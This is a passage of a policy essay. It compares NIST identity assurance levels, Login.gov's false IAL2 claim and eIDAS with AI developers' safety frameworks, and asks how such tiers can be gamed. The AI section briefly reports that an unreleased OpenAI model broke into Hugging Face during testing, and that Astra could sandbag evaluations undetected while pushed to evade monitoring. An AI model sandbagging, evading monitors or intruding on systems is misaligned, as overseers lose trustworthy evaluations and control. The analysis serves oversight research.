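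Certification hasn't kept every impostor out. Cruz Cain testified that suspected fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's IAL2 process, as GSA disclosed in a May 2025 contract document. Login.gov's anti-fraud team investigated all the accounts and found signs of fraud. It expected such attempts to become much more sophisticated, and GSA wanted to add another layer of verification.

The certificate is also for the 2017 edition of NIST's guidelines. In August 2026, Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2026) still listed certification against the current edition as in progress.

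A false claim would now do more damage than it did in 2018, because Login.gov has more than 180 million accounts and has become the federal government's default. *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), a White House memorandum, requires agencies that need identity proofing to use Login.gov's unless they determine that it doesn't suit a particular service. Agencies that want more protection against fraud should add it on their own side whenever practical instead of rejecting Login.gov's credentials. That leaves them less room to act on their doubts. Vought also wrote that Login.gov "should maintain an independent assessment" of its levels, which is sensible, but a requirement would have been better.

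The label already matters in disputes over which provider to use. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire*, reported that two senators were asking the Treasury to reconsider requiring ID.me, a private provider, for access to savings bonds. They argued in part that Login.gov offers proofing that meets IAL2.

### Broken rules and weak rules

Most of the documented harm came from breaking rules, but the cases differ in how much the rules helped.

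| Case | What failed | Did the rules permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Get Transcript | The trigger, the controls and the monitoring | No, according to TIGTA |
| e-Services | The controls, despite a correct rating | No |
| Credit-file questions in 2019 | The controls | Yes at IAL1; not as the only verification at IAL2 |
| Login.gov, 2018 to 2022 | The controls and the claim | No |
| Suspected fraud in Login.gov's IAL2 process | Possibly the strength of the required controls | Apparently yes |

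The IRS broke the standard for assessing risk, but Bolten's scheme also let agencies rate their own services. Nobody outside the IRS had to agree with its rating before millions of people's tax records went online. GSA had similar freedom in practice, and it charged other agencies for IAL2 for about three years without an independent certificate. The rules didn't permit the false rating or the false claim, but they made both easy to maintain.

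Of these cases, the suspected fraud of 2025 is the most likely example of harm that the rules allowed, because impostors seem to have passed a process that included the required face match. But determined attackers sometimes get past sound controls, and GSA's disclosure doesn't establish how often impostors succeeded or whether every check ran properly.

None of these services reached a level by combining weak checks. Login.gov had several checks, but under NIST's rule they correctly did not count as IAL2 without the face comparison. Get Transcript had several steps, but under NIST's rule about factors they made up only one factor. In both cases, an auditor only had to apply the rule to find that the service fell short. The argument against combining weak checks therefore has to rest on rules that allowed it, such as the old rule that counted two Level 2 logins as Level 3.

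## How did the identity standards change?

NIST has rewritten its identity rules twice since thieves got into the IRS's tax records. In 2017 it split the single scale into three, and in 2025 it changed which combinations of evidence and checks qualify for IAL2. The 2025 edition rules out several combinations of weak checks that used to qualify. It also lets a provider reach IAL2 without facial comparison, the check Login.gov lacked when it claimed that level.

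### Breaking up the single number

Because the scales are separate, an anonymous health-advice site can ask for AAL2 and skip identity proofing. NIST (2022) explained in an FAQ that this lets a service avoid collecting sensitive information it would then have to protect.

Splitting up the scale also showed how little some of its levels differed. For login, the biggest difference between Levels 1 and 2 was that the minimum password length rose from six characters to eight. For proofing, NIST called the differences between Levels 2 and 3 "trivial". A compliant Level 2 service combined IAL2 proofing "at best" with only a password, so an agency would check someone's identity and then protect her account with something a thief could guess. An executive order already forbade this for accounts that held personal information.

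The 2017 edition also removed security questions as a separate kind of authenticator. NIST's *Change Log* describes them as "special cases of (often very weak) passwords". Before the change, the answer to a security question, such as the name of a first pet, could be combined with a text message to rank at the same level as a cryptographic key.

Separate scales prevent a strong login from making up for weak proofing. They don't prevent weak combinations within one scale, and a relying party that received "IAL2" still didn't learn which of the three evidence options the provider had used. The split also left a gap at the bottom of the proofing scale, because NIST prohibited a provider that supported only IAL1 from validating or verifying anything about its users.

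Justin Richer, who also worked on NIST's guidelines, and Leif Johansson proposed going further. Their *Vectors of Trust* (2018), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8485, replaces the single level with a short string of codes. The codes describe how the provider verified the user's identity, what kind of credential the user logged in with, how the provider issues and replaces credentials, and how its message reached the relying party. For example, "P1.Cc.Ab" describes a pseudonymous user, a shared secret such as a password, and a signed message carried by the user's browser. It has no code for credential management, so the provider makes no claim about how it issues or replaces credentials.

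Under this scheme, the relying party sees the separate parts rather than a combined result, and decides which strings it will accept. Every relying party therefore needs its own policy, and both sides need the same definitions of the codes. The codes also limit how much detail the relying party gets. In the specification's own sample set, one proofing code covers both people who appeared in person and people who applied remotely, so two very different risks again share one label.

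### What earns IAL2 since 2025

NIST spent nearly four years on the current edition of its Digital Identity Guidelines and received about 6,000 comments, according to *Let's get Digital! Updated Digital Identity Guidelines are Here!* NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* contains the new proofing rules, which are stricter than the 2017 rules for IAL2 in some ways and looser in others.

| | 2017 edition | 2025 edition |
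|---|---|---|
| Accepted evidence | One SUPERIOR or STRONG piece, if its issuer had itself collected two such pieces and confirmed this one directly; or two STRONG; or one STRONG plus two FAIR | One SUPERIOR; or two STRONG; or one STRONG plus one FAIR |
| What a remote applicant must show to be hers | The strongest piece | Every piece |
| How she can show it | A comparison with her face or another biometric | A comparison, a mailed code for some evidence, or a login to a linked account |
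| Quizzes about her past | Allowed for one FAIR piece | Banned for verification |
| Expired documents | Not accepted | The provider sets a policy, and relying parties decide whether to accept it |

One FAIR document is now enough where two were required, but the change in the second row matters more in practice. Under the old rules, a thief with three of a woman's documents faced only one comparison. If he applies remotely now, he must show that each document he presents belongs to him. Requiring fewer documents but checking each one is the better rule, because every document the thief presents now adds a check he must pass. For applicants who appear in person before a member of staff, the provider still needs to check ownership of only the strongest piece.

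NIST also tightened what counts as good evidence. It lists a phone account as FAIR, an ordinary driving licence as STRONG, and a US passport or a licence held on a phone as SUPERIOR. But a document counts as SUPERIOR only if the provider checks the issuer's digital signature. A provider that only photographs a passport has to treat it as STRONG and ask for more evidence. A STRONG document from a careful issuer is also no longer enough on its own for IAL2.

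One SUPERIOR document is now enough, regardless of what its issuer collected. The standard therefore relies heavily on the issuers of digital licences, whose practices are not yet settled. NIST's *Updated Draft Guidelines* (2026), released in November, add advice on revoking mobile licences and are open for comment until 20 December.

The evidence lists for IAL2 and IAL3 are now identical, whereas in 2017 they could differ by a single FAIR document. The levels now differ because an IAL3 applicant must go to a site the provider controls, deal with a trained agent there or over a video link, and leave a biometric sample on file. This is a much more useful difference than one more document, because an impostor with good documents still has to appear in person and have his own fingerprints or face recorded. But IAL3 has become easier in one respect. Staff may now compare the applicant with her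 photograph by eye, while the 2017 edition required a biometric comparison.

The revision also closed the gap at the lowest level. IAL1 now requires one piece of evidence, a check of the applicant's details against reliable records, and some proof that the evidence belongs to the applicant. NIST describes services that check nothing separately, as "no identity proofing". Login.gov's older process looks much closer to the new IAL1 than to either of the levels GSA used for it. If this level had existed in 2018, GSA could have described the service accurately when selling it.

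### Reaching IAL2 without a face match

The 2025 edition groups the ways of showing ownership into three pathways. Providers should offer more than one and may combine them.

| Pathway | For a STRONG document | For a FAIR one |
|---|---|---|
| Non-biometric | A member of staff compares the applicant's face with the photograph, or she returns a code posted to the address on the document | The same comparison, or a code sent to a validated postal address or phone |
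| Digital evidence | She logs in, with two factors, to an account related to the document | She logs in to the account, reports the amount of a tiny payment into it, or returns a code sent to it |
| Biometric | Software compares her face or another feature with the document or with records linked to it | The same comparison |

The biggest concession is that a posted code can now replace the face comparison, provided an authoritative source has confirmed the address. In 2017, a remote applicant had to complete the face comparison and also return a code sent to a confirmed address.

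NIST defends the use of letters by arguing that they provide "reasonable deterrence against scaled, high-volume attacks" and make thieves wait for their money. It presents the letter as an option for people whose faces the software fails to match, or who have little access to technology. This option largely answers the objections that EPIC and others raised to compulsory face matching.

The rule is much weaker against someone close to the victim. The son in the earlier example has his mother's licence and can pick up her phone. If he can also open her post, he can present the licence as STRONG evidence and the phone account as FAIR evidence, then return the code posted for the licence and the code texted for the phone account. The provider will have checked ownership of both pieces, as the rule requires, but both checks will have failed because he lives in her house.

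NIST admits that family members can intercept the letters and that fraudsters can have post forwarded. It advises organisations that expect such attacks to offer other methods or add controls, but a provider that ignores this advice still meets IAL2, a level NIST designed to protect against the theft of evidence. For this combination, NIST should probably have required providers to send the two codes to places that the same person is unlikely to reach, or at least to back up one of the codes with a face comparison.

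Some related protections are also optional. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* recommends that providers check whether a phone number has recently moved to a new user or device, which would catch some thieves who persuade a phone company to transfer a victim's number. But every provider must check death records, partly because relatives exploit the identities of people who have died. This check does not protect living people, such as a mother, from relatives who do the same.

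### Passing on the route

NIST's best answer to this weakness is to require disclosure. A provider that offers several pathways must record which ones each user followed and make that information available to relying parties. If a user followed the non-biometric pathway, the provider must also record whether it relied on a mailed code or a visual comparison.

In the invented example of three routes, an agency that knew only the level had to plan for the weakest route, which let through 20% of impostors. If the agency knows the route, it can delay bank detail changes for a week for users who came in by the weakest one, and leave the other 98% of honest users alone. The agency then loses much less by making an exception for people with few documents, so it has less reason to refuse them.

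The wording leaves a gap, though, because the provider can supply the information in the login message, through a software interface, "or as part of their trust agreement", meaning its contract with the relying party. A contract can list the pathways a provider offers, but it can't realistically record which one a particular applicant used. An agency that wants to treat users differently based on their pathway should insist on the login message or the software interface. The rule doesn't require it to do so, or to act on the information once it has it.

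NIST also requires providers to assess the risk of each option and to design the options so that they "provide comparable assurance in aggregate". This presumably means that each option, taken as a whole, should be about as hard to beat as the others. Strict enforcement would stop a provider from offering the 20% option alongside the 2% one. But NIST sets no figure for how close the options have to be, and providers make the comparison themselves.

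### When may one control replace another?

The 2017 edition let agencies substitute controls they could show to be "comparable". When agencies asked what that meant, NIST answered that a substitute must address the same risk as the control it replaces. In NIST's example, which closely resembles the Login.gov case, an agency should not replace the comparison between an applicant's face and her document with the collection of more data about her. The extra data may expose an invented or altered identity, but it does not address the use of a stolen document. This test rules out the defence that Login.gov met the "spirit" of IAL2.

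In 2022 NIST only recommended that agencies document the risk that remains when they use a substitute control, but the current edition requires it. A relying party must now also review a provider's compensating controls against the risk it is willing to accept, and enter them in its own records, before it connects to the provider. GSA's customers could fairly say they didn't know, but the new requirements make that difficult for a customer to claim.

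Two of the new clauses leave a possible loophole in NIST's ban on using quizzes about the applicant's past to verify identity. A provider may still use the quizzes in its fraud programme, and it may use fraud measures as compensating controls if it declares them as deviations. It could therefore try to bring the quiz back as a compensating control. It would have to tell every relying party beforehand and would struggle to argue that a quiz is comparable to a face match, but NIST could have closed the loophole with one sentence.

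Measurement would settle most arguments about comparability, but the edition is less strict about it. NIST added metrics for judging how an identity system performs over time, but only recommends them. It also says that providers *should* hire independent testers to attack their fraud controls. The two should be used together because fraud figures count only the impostors somebody caught. A route that thieves find very easy may produce few reports, and a tester who sends fake applications through it would discover how easy it is.

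ATARC's *Implementation Guide* (2026), written by a working group on identity management to help organisations move to the new edition, describes the change as one from compliance checklists to "Holistic Risk Management". That description is fair, and the change helps organisations that are honest and measure their results. Other organisations now have more decisions to get wrong, and auditors have fewer specific requirements to cite against them. The IRS rated its tax records as low risk under a scheme that trusted agencies to assess their own risks.

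### A text code and a security key at the same level

A password with a texted code and a security key unlocked with a fingerprint both count as two factors, so counting factors can't distinguish them. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* accept both at AAL2.

A fake login page can relay a password and a texted code to the real site, but this attack fails against the security key. When the user registers the key with a website, it creates a secret tied to that site's address. At login, the browser gives the key the address of the page that is actually open, and the key signs a reply that is valid only for that address. The real site will therefore reject a reply signed on a fake page, even if the user suspects nothing.

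AAL2 requires at least one authenticator to resist replay, which stops a thief from reusing an old code but not from passing on a fresh one.

NIST already had misgivings about text messages in 2017. *Mic Drop*, its announcement of the three scales that year, listed "plain old SMS" among the things agencies would have to give up, though it allowed SMS with extra measures. NIST chose to mark ageing authenticators as *restricted*, and applied the mark to codes sent by text or voice over the phone network. The 2025 edition keeps it. An agency that uses a restricted authenticator has to offer at least one unrestricted alternative, tell users about the risk, and include the added risk to users in its assessment. It also needs a plan for when NIST stops accepting the method.

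Marking a method as restricted is a sensible way to retire something that millions of people rely on, because it gives everyone notice. But a login with a password and a restricted text-message code is still AAL2, so the relying party sees the same label as it would for a security key. The agency must have a migration plan but doesn't have to set a date for carrying it out.

The 2025 edition is stricter and requires every service at AAL2 to offer at least one phishing-resistant way to log in. Federal agencies must require their own staff, contractors and partners to use such a method to reach federal systems. For members of the public at AAL2, NIST says services should encourage its use but doesn't require it. At AAL3, everyone must use a phishing-resistant method.

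The clerk who processes a benefit therefore has to log in with something like a security key, while the woman who receives it may keep using text messages. Offering her a key protects her only if she accepts it. Even then, if the site keeps text messages as a backup, an attacker can choose to log in that way instead.

NIST is more lenient with the public to preserve access, as it was with the mailed code, because not everybody can buy or manage a key. That reason is getting weaker, because the 2025 edition also accepts *synced passkeys* at AAL2, which are keys stored on a user's own devices and copied between them. AAL3 excludes them because a key that can be copied can also leak. As more people get passkeys without buying anything, NIST will find it harder to justify leaving the texted code at AAL2.

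### Levels that name the attacker

The European Union has tried another way of telling strong combinations from weak ones. Its identity law, the eIDAS Regulation, has three levels called low, substantial and high. *Guidance for the application of the levels of assurance* sets out the legal requirements with a commentary, and some of these requirements are similar to NIST's. For instance, a login at the substantial level needs two factors of different kinds and a proof that changes every time.

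The law then adds a test that no list of controls can satisfy by itself. It must be "highly unlikely" that an attacker of a stated strength could defeat the login by means such as guessing, eavesdropping or replay. The attacker has "enhanced-basic" potential at low, moderate potential at substantial and high potential at high. To judge how much potential an attack needs, the guidance suggests looking at five things:

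- how long the attack takes to prepare and carry out
- how much technical expertise it needs
- how much the attacker must know about this particular system
- what opportunities he has to attack it
- what equipment he must get hold of

Assessors should also ask whether the attack works on one user at a time or on all users at once. They may not count the chance that the police will catch the attacker.

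The password and text message meet the rule on factors at the substantial level, and the code changes every time. But under the guidance, assessors should also consider phishing and interception, and look at the whole login, including how the code reaches the user. If a moderately capable attacker can run a page that relays codes, an assessor has grounds to refuse the level even though the login meets the rule on factors. Factors also "should be chosen in a way to counter different threats/attack vectors", according to the guidance, which comes close to a rule against shared weaknesses.

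NIST also describes its proofing levels by the attacks they should limit, but only in an introduction that it labels informative, which means nobody has to comply with it. A provider that carries out every listed control therefore conforms to IAL2 even if the attacks keep succeeding. Under the European rule for logins, a successful attack of the stated strength is evidence that the scheme misses its level. The level can also keep up with attackers without a new edition of the rule. For example, the guidance says schemes should keep re-evaluating their defences against real-time image manipulation with AI.

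The drawback is that assessors have to use judgement. "Highly unlikely" has no numerical definition, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether an attack takes moderate or high potential. The European rules for enrolment still contain lists of alternatives. At the substantial level, for example, a scheme can rely on identity checks that a bank or tax office made earlier for another purpose, as long as an accredited assessor confirms that they give equivalent assurance.

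Someone therefore has to check the judgement, and the EU partly leaves this to governments with a stake in it. A member state that wants other countries to accept its scheme notifies the European Commission, and experts from other member states can peer-review the scheme beforehand. They have a reason to examine it closely, because their own public services may soon have to admit people who log in with it. GSA's customers had the same interest in the truth about Login.gov, but no formal chance to inspect it before they signed. Peer reviewers also have a reason to be polite, since their own country's scheme may be reviewed next.

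### Certifying the provider

The United States relies more on private certification. Kantara Initiative (2020), a non-profit that approves identity services, turned the 2017 proofing rules into criteria for assessing providers at IAL2 and IAL3. *NIST's Special Publication 800-63A Conformance Criteria* restates the binding rules and provides non-binding guidance on how to assess compliance.

Certification can catch a provider that advertises a check it doesn't perform, which is the plainest failure in the identity record. An assessor who asked Login.gov in 2018 to show its face comparison would have found that it had none. Certification helps less when the rules themselves accept a poor combination of checks. If a provider mails its codes to properly validated addresses, an assessor has to pass that control, even if he worries that someone else in the household could use them.

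Certificates also go out of date, as Login.gov's did when the 2025 edition came out. NIST has been helping providers catch up. Singal (2026) reported in October, in *NIST launches resource hub to support SP 800-63-4 implementation*, that the agency had opened a website with conformance criteria and answers to common questions.

While certificates under both the 2017 and 2025 editions remain valid, two providers can hold IAL2 certificates that cover different checks. The 2017 edition requires the provider to compare the applicant with her identity document, whereas the 2025 edition lets it send her a letter instead. A relying party that cares about the difference has to ask which edition a certificate covers and, if it is the 2025 edition, which pathway each user took.

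## Are AI safety frameworks built the same way?

AI safety frameworks have the same three parts as identity standards, but one company usually controls all three. NIST decides what IAL2 requires, a provider such as Login.gov claims to meet it, and an agency decides whether IAL2 is enough for its service. OpenAI defined its High tier, tests its own models against it, chooses the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. To set the required controls, some frameworks list practices, some name an attacker the controls should stop, and some require only a convincing argument.

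### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open new routes. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

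The same tier requires different controls in different areas, so readers need to know which area a High rating covers to know which safeguards it requires. For a High rating in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires the same security controls and misuse safeguards as in biology. It also requires safeguards against *misalignment* (harmful action by the model that nobody asked for) before large-scale internal use. For a High rating in self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

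The security controls are a list that OpenAI commits to, including multi-factor login for staff, security monitoring around the clock and regular outside audits. An auditor could check most of it in the way that an assessor checks IAL2. The misuse safeguards work differently. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI has to cover every plausible known route to harm with at least one of three claims:

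- *Robustness*: users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting round its refusals.
- *Usage monitoring*: OpenAI stops the people misusing the model before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- *Trust-based access*: the people who get access won't use it to cause severe harm.

OpenAI gives examples of controls that could support each claim, but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. Identity verification is one example under trust-based access, but OpenAI doesn't specify how strong it should be. Under this wording, a developer could support an AI tier with an identity check that doesn't meet IAL1, if its reviewers found the whole argument convincing.

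A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that OpenAI isn't committing to much because the safeguard sections mostly leave out the level of assurance. This is a bit harsh, because OpenAI promises to choose a measure of effectiveness and a passing mark for each safeguard. But it chooses the marks for each release and doesn't publish them as part of the tier. It is as if NIST told identity providers to compare faces accurately but let each provider set its own accuracy standard.

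The Critical tier has even less in it. Instead of listing required controls, as the High tier does, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this tier, but Astra reached it before the update. The company delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI published a post that both set out what safeguards for a Critical cyber model must achieve and declared Astra's sufficient. It released the model two days later.

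OpenAI does not seem to have published its promised update to the Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 version appears to be the latest. OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to "codify these practices". Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers its safeguards from training through to release. OpenAI's separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

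OpenAI does not need anyone outside the company to agree that a model's safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate makes that decision. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the same person appoints its members and may act without consulting it. The strongest check is the board's power to reverse the decision, though the board has to learn of a problem first. One of its committees can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders.

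### Security levels that name the thief

A model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Anyone who steals the file can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and can usually train away its refusals. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Each level is a statement about which attackers the developer could probably stop:

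1. Amateurs with a few days and up to about $1,000.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, with a few weeks and up to $10,000.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders, with several months and up to $1 million.
4. Routine operations by leading state agencies, with a year and up to $10 million.
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with years and up to $1 billion.

This is close to the European approach to logins, in which an attacker of stated strength must be "highly unlikely" to succeed. RAND also suggests practices for each level, but adopting them is not enough to reach it. A developer that had adopted every practice for level 3 would still not be at level 3 if a criminal gang could easily take the weights. This makes the scale hard to game by completing a checklist, but it also makes claims hard to verify, because no developer can test its security against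 a year-long attack by an actual foreign intelligence service.

The scale covers only theft. A developer at level 4 could still have a model that gives dangerous advice to any subscriber, so a framework needs a separate rule for misuse.

### Google DeepMind, G42 and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale. The third version, from September 2025, recommends a RAND level for each misuse or AI-research trigger, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. It recommends level 2 for a model that gives significant help with biological or cyber attacks, level 3 for one that substantially accelerates AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate that research. These RAND levels specify the attacker that protections against theft should withstand. For misuse, Google DeepMind instead relies on a safety case, an argument that its own corporate governance body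 must find adequate before general release.

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, published the framework that looks most like an identity standard. It has two four-level scales, one for *deployment mitigations*, the safeguards on how people use a model, and one for *security mitigations*. The framework requires a given level on each scale for a dangerous ability in biology or cybersecurity. As with IAL and AAL, a high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on the other. Each level combines an aim with examples of suitable practices, so two models could have the same deployment level but quite different safeguards. NIST's levels have the same ambiguity.

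Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- standing in for the scarce experts needed to design new ones
- being trusted with so much sensitive access that sabotage by the model could plausibly lead to catastrophe
- automating research in important fields, beginning with AI

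One column of controls lists Anthropic's own plans, such as keeping its filters for dangerous requests at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. The other lists recommendations for the whole industry, which mostly call for a "strong argument" that the risk is low instead of the numbered safety levels Anthropic used before. For the two most demanding misuse thresholds, Anthropic expects the recommended security to be roughly RAND's level 4.

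Anthropic expects to meet some of those recommendations but won't promise to follow them unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would determine the pace of development. Whether Anthropic meets its tier therefore depends on whether it is judged by its own commitments or by its stricter recommendations for everyone. If an identity provider published one set of checks for itself and a stricter set for everyone, people would ask which set its certificate covered.

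| Framework | Trigger | Required controls | Who accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in one of three areas | High: listed security controls, plus "sufficient" safeguards in two areas. Critical: not specified in advance | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A Critical Capability Level | A recommended RAND level; a safety case for misuse | A corporate governance body |
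| Anthropic, July 2026 | One of four thresholds | Company plans; strong arguments recommended for the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a trust as well |
| G42, February 2025 | Dangerous ability in biology or cybersecurity | A numbered level on each of two scales | An internal governance board |

The last column is the least like identity assurance. Anthropic goes furthest towards outside review. About once a year it commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the safeguards work. Outside review of the risk assessment itself is compulsory if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, asks for it. It is otherwise compulsory only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the assessment leaves out information that an outside researcher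 would need. Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. This is a useful protection, since GSA's false claim lasted for years while few people knew it was false.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The paper gives each company a score on every criterion, along with the passages that support the score, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

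The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, for a policy it has since replaced, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. This is decent evidence that companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

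Some of the specific findings are more informative about gaming than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a figure, a company defines acceptable risk by whatever safeguards it chooses. The IRS made a similar mistake when it rated its tax records as low risk because it assumed the existing controls worked. Most companies also qualified their most important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

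The researchers acknowledge that they graded documents, which may not reflect what the companies do. A company with strong protections but little documentation would score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and another team might have scored the same sentence differently. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by a team that included Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, so a company that disagrees with his approach to risk management will probably disagree with its grade.

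The total also lets a high score in one group offset low scores in the others, which the British identity rules prevent by forbidding services to add up their scores. If the four groups counted equally, a company that scored 20% in three of them and 75% in governance, the peer ceiling for that group, would average 34% and tie with the leader. It could do this by appointing a risk officer and setting up committees, while its safeguards stayed as vague as before. Readers can see this much more easily in the individual scores than in the ranking, and the risk treatment scores are the best place to start when judging whether a tier is any good.

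### Where the comparison holds

Three conditions allowed weak combinations of controls in identity assurance. A single label covered several controls, the wording let the organisation choose between them, and the organisation saved money by choosing weaker ones. OpenAI's framework meets the first two conditions, because "High" can cover refusals, monitoring, access rules and security, and OpenAI chooses the combination.

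The third condition holds too, because AI safeguards are expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It had also stopped some training for two weeks. Safeguards annoy customers as well, and OpenAI expected Astra's to slow down or block some legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Identity providers have the same problem when a strict check turns away honest applicants. AI developers and identity providers can both say, sometimes correctly, that a cheaper check is kinder to users.

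The comparison shows only that the incentive and the opportunity to game a tier are both present, as they were at GSA. None of this is evidence that OpenAI did so. It paid for the monitoring and announced the cost, and the framework's text hadn't specified that control.

However, the companies' incentives differ from GSA's. GSA charged agencies for IAL2, so it gained by claiming a higher level than it had reached. An AI developer at first gains from a lower capability tier, because a High rating brings costs and few customers pay extra for it. In that respect, it is more like the IRS rating its own records as low risk. Once a model reaches a tier, the developer gains by describing its safeguards as stronger than they are. Gaming could therefore appear as understated capabilities in disputes over thresholds and as overstated protections in disputes over safeguards.

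### Quiet years prove little

Identity fraud happens constantly, so weak controls eventually become apparent. The IRS, for example, could count fraudulent returns and refunds. The severe harms that AI frameworks address are so rare that a developer could use bad safeguards for years without one occurring.

Suppose 10,000 impostors try to pass an identity check. A check that lets through 2% will admit about 200 of them, and one that lets through 20% will admit about 2,000, so anyone with the fraud figures can tell the two apart. AI safeguards are much harder to tell apart by their results. Suppose a good set leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year and a bad set leaves a 1 in 100 chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, with the good set and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, with the bad one. Someone who first thought a developer was equally likely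 to have either set would still put a 48% probability on the bad one after ten years without a catastrophe.

This makes gaming easier, because the outcome that would expose it rarely happens, and nobody wants to wait for it. Smaller failures do happen, and they can reveal missing controls. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in was damaging, but far less so than the harms the framework exists to prevent.

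Developers can also test the parts of a safeguard with few resources. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing an identity service on that scale would take many actors and forged licences. Once a model is public, outsiders can also attack it without asking the developer. In this respect, gaming is harder in AI than in identity, at least for misuse safeguards that anyone with an account can probe. The public does not test security against theft in this way, or the controls on models a company uses only internally.

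The results need more careful interpretation than fraud figures do, partly because a model, unlike a forged licence, can behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that, in tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected.

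### Writing your own tier

GSA couldn't change NIST's rule, so it had to either meet it or break it. An AI developer can rewrite a tier that becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to its framework after the advisory group makes a recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A developer that lowers its own requirements stays compliant throughout, so an auditor would find no breach.

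This difference probably makes gaming easiest, and it goes beyond the definition of compliance-floor gaming, which assumes a fixed floor. Stelling and colleagues found cases in which companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They couldn't easily tell which changes were sensible corrections, because many companies didn't publish a log of changes with reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish change logs, so readers can at least see what changed.

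The one real advantage of self-written rules is speed. OpenAI extended its monitoring as soon as it suspected that Astra was Critical. An AI tier revised as slowly as NIST's guidelines would apply to models that were no longer in use.

Unlike identity services, AI developers also have a reason to consider each other's rules. A thief who wants a particular person's tax records has to get into the IRS, and weak checks on another website don't help him. But someone who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever company's model is least protected. OpenAI therefore allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

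Those conditions are sensible, and a change made under them would be a documented departure. But it would fail NIST's test for a compensating control, because the replacement has to address the same risk as the original control, and a rival's carelessness doesn't address any risk. If several developers have similar clauses, each can also lower its safeguards a little after the others do. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening.

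### Nobody orders a level

An agency that uses an identity provider chooses the assurance level it needs, because it is harmed if an impostor gets in. It can ask which pathway a user took, refuse a compensating control or find another provider. These powers didn't protect GSA's customers, but they meant that 22 agencies had paid for a specific level and hadn't received it.

The people most at risk from a dangerous model usually have no dealings with its developer, so they can't demand a strong tier. A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack, for example, may never have bought anything from the company whose model the attacker used. The developer's customers do have bargaining power, but many would use it to ask for fewer refusals and faster answers, so they may prefer a weak tier. This makes the tiers easier to game, and better wording can't fully make up for it.

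AI developers do have one less reason than GSA had to hide a failure. GSA was billing for IAL2, so telling the truth would have meant admitting that it had charged for a service it didn't provide. A developer that finds a hole in its High safeguards has no such charges to refund, and can sometimes earn some credit by fixing the hole and publishing an account of what happened. OpenAI did roughly that after the Hugging Face break-in, though by then another company had already been hacked.

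Outside reviewers could do part of the relying party's job. The reviewers Anthropic appoints under its policy must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements, including over what Anthropic redacted. But they can't reject the model, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead after reading an unfavourable review.

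## Can a developer stay below a threshold by how it reads or measures it?

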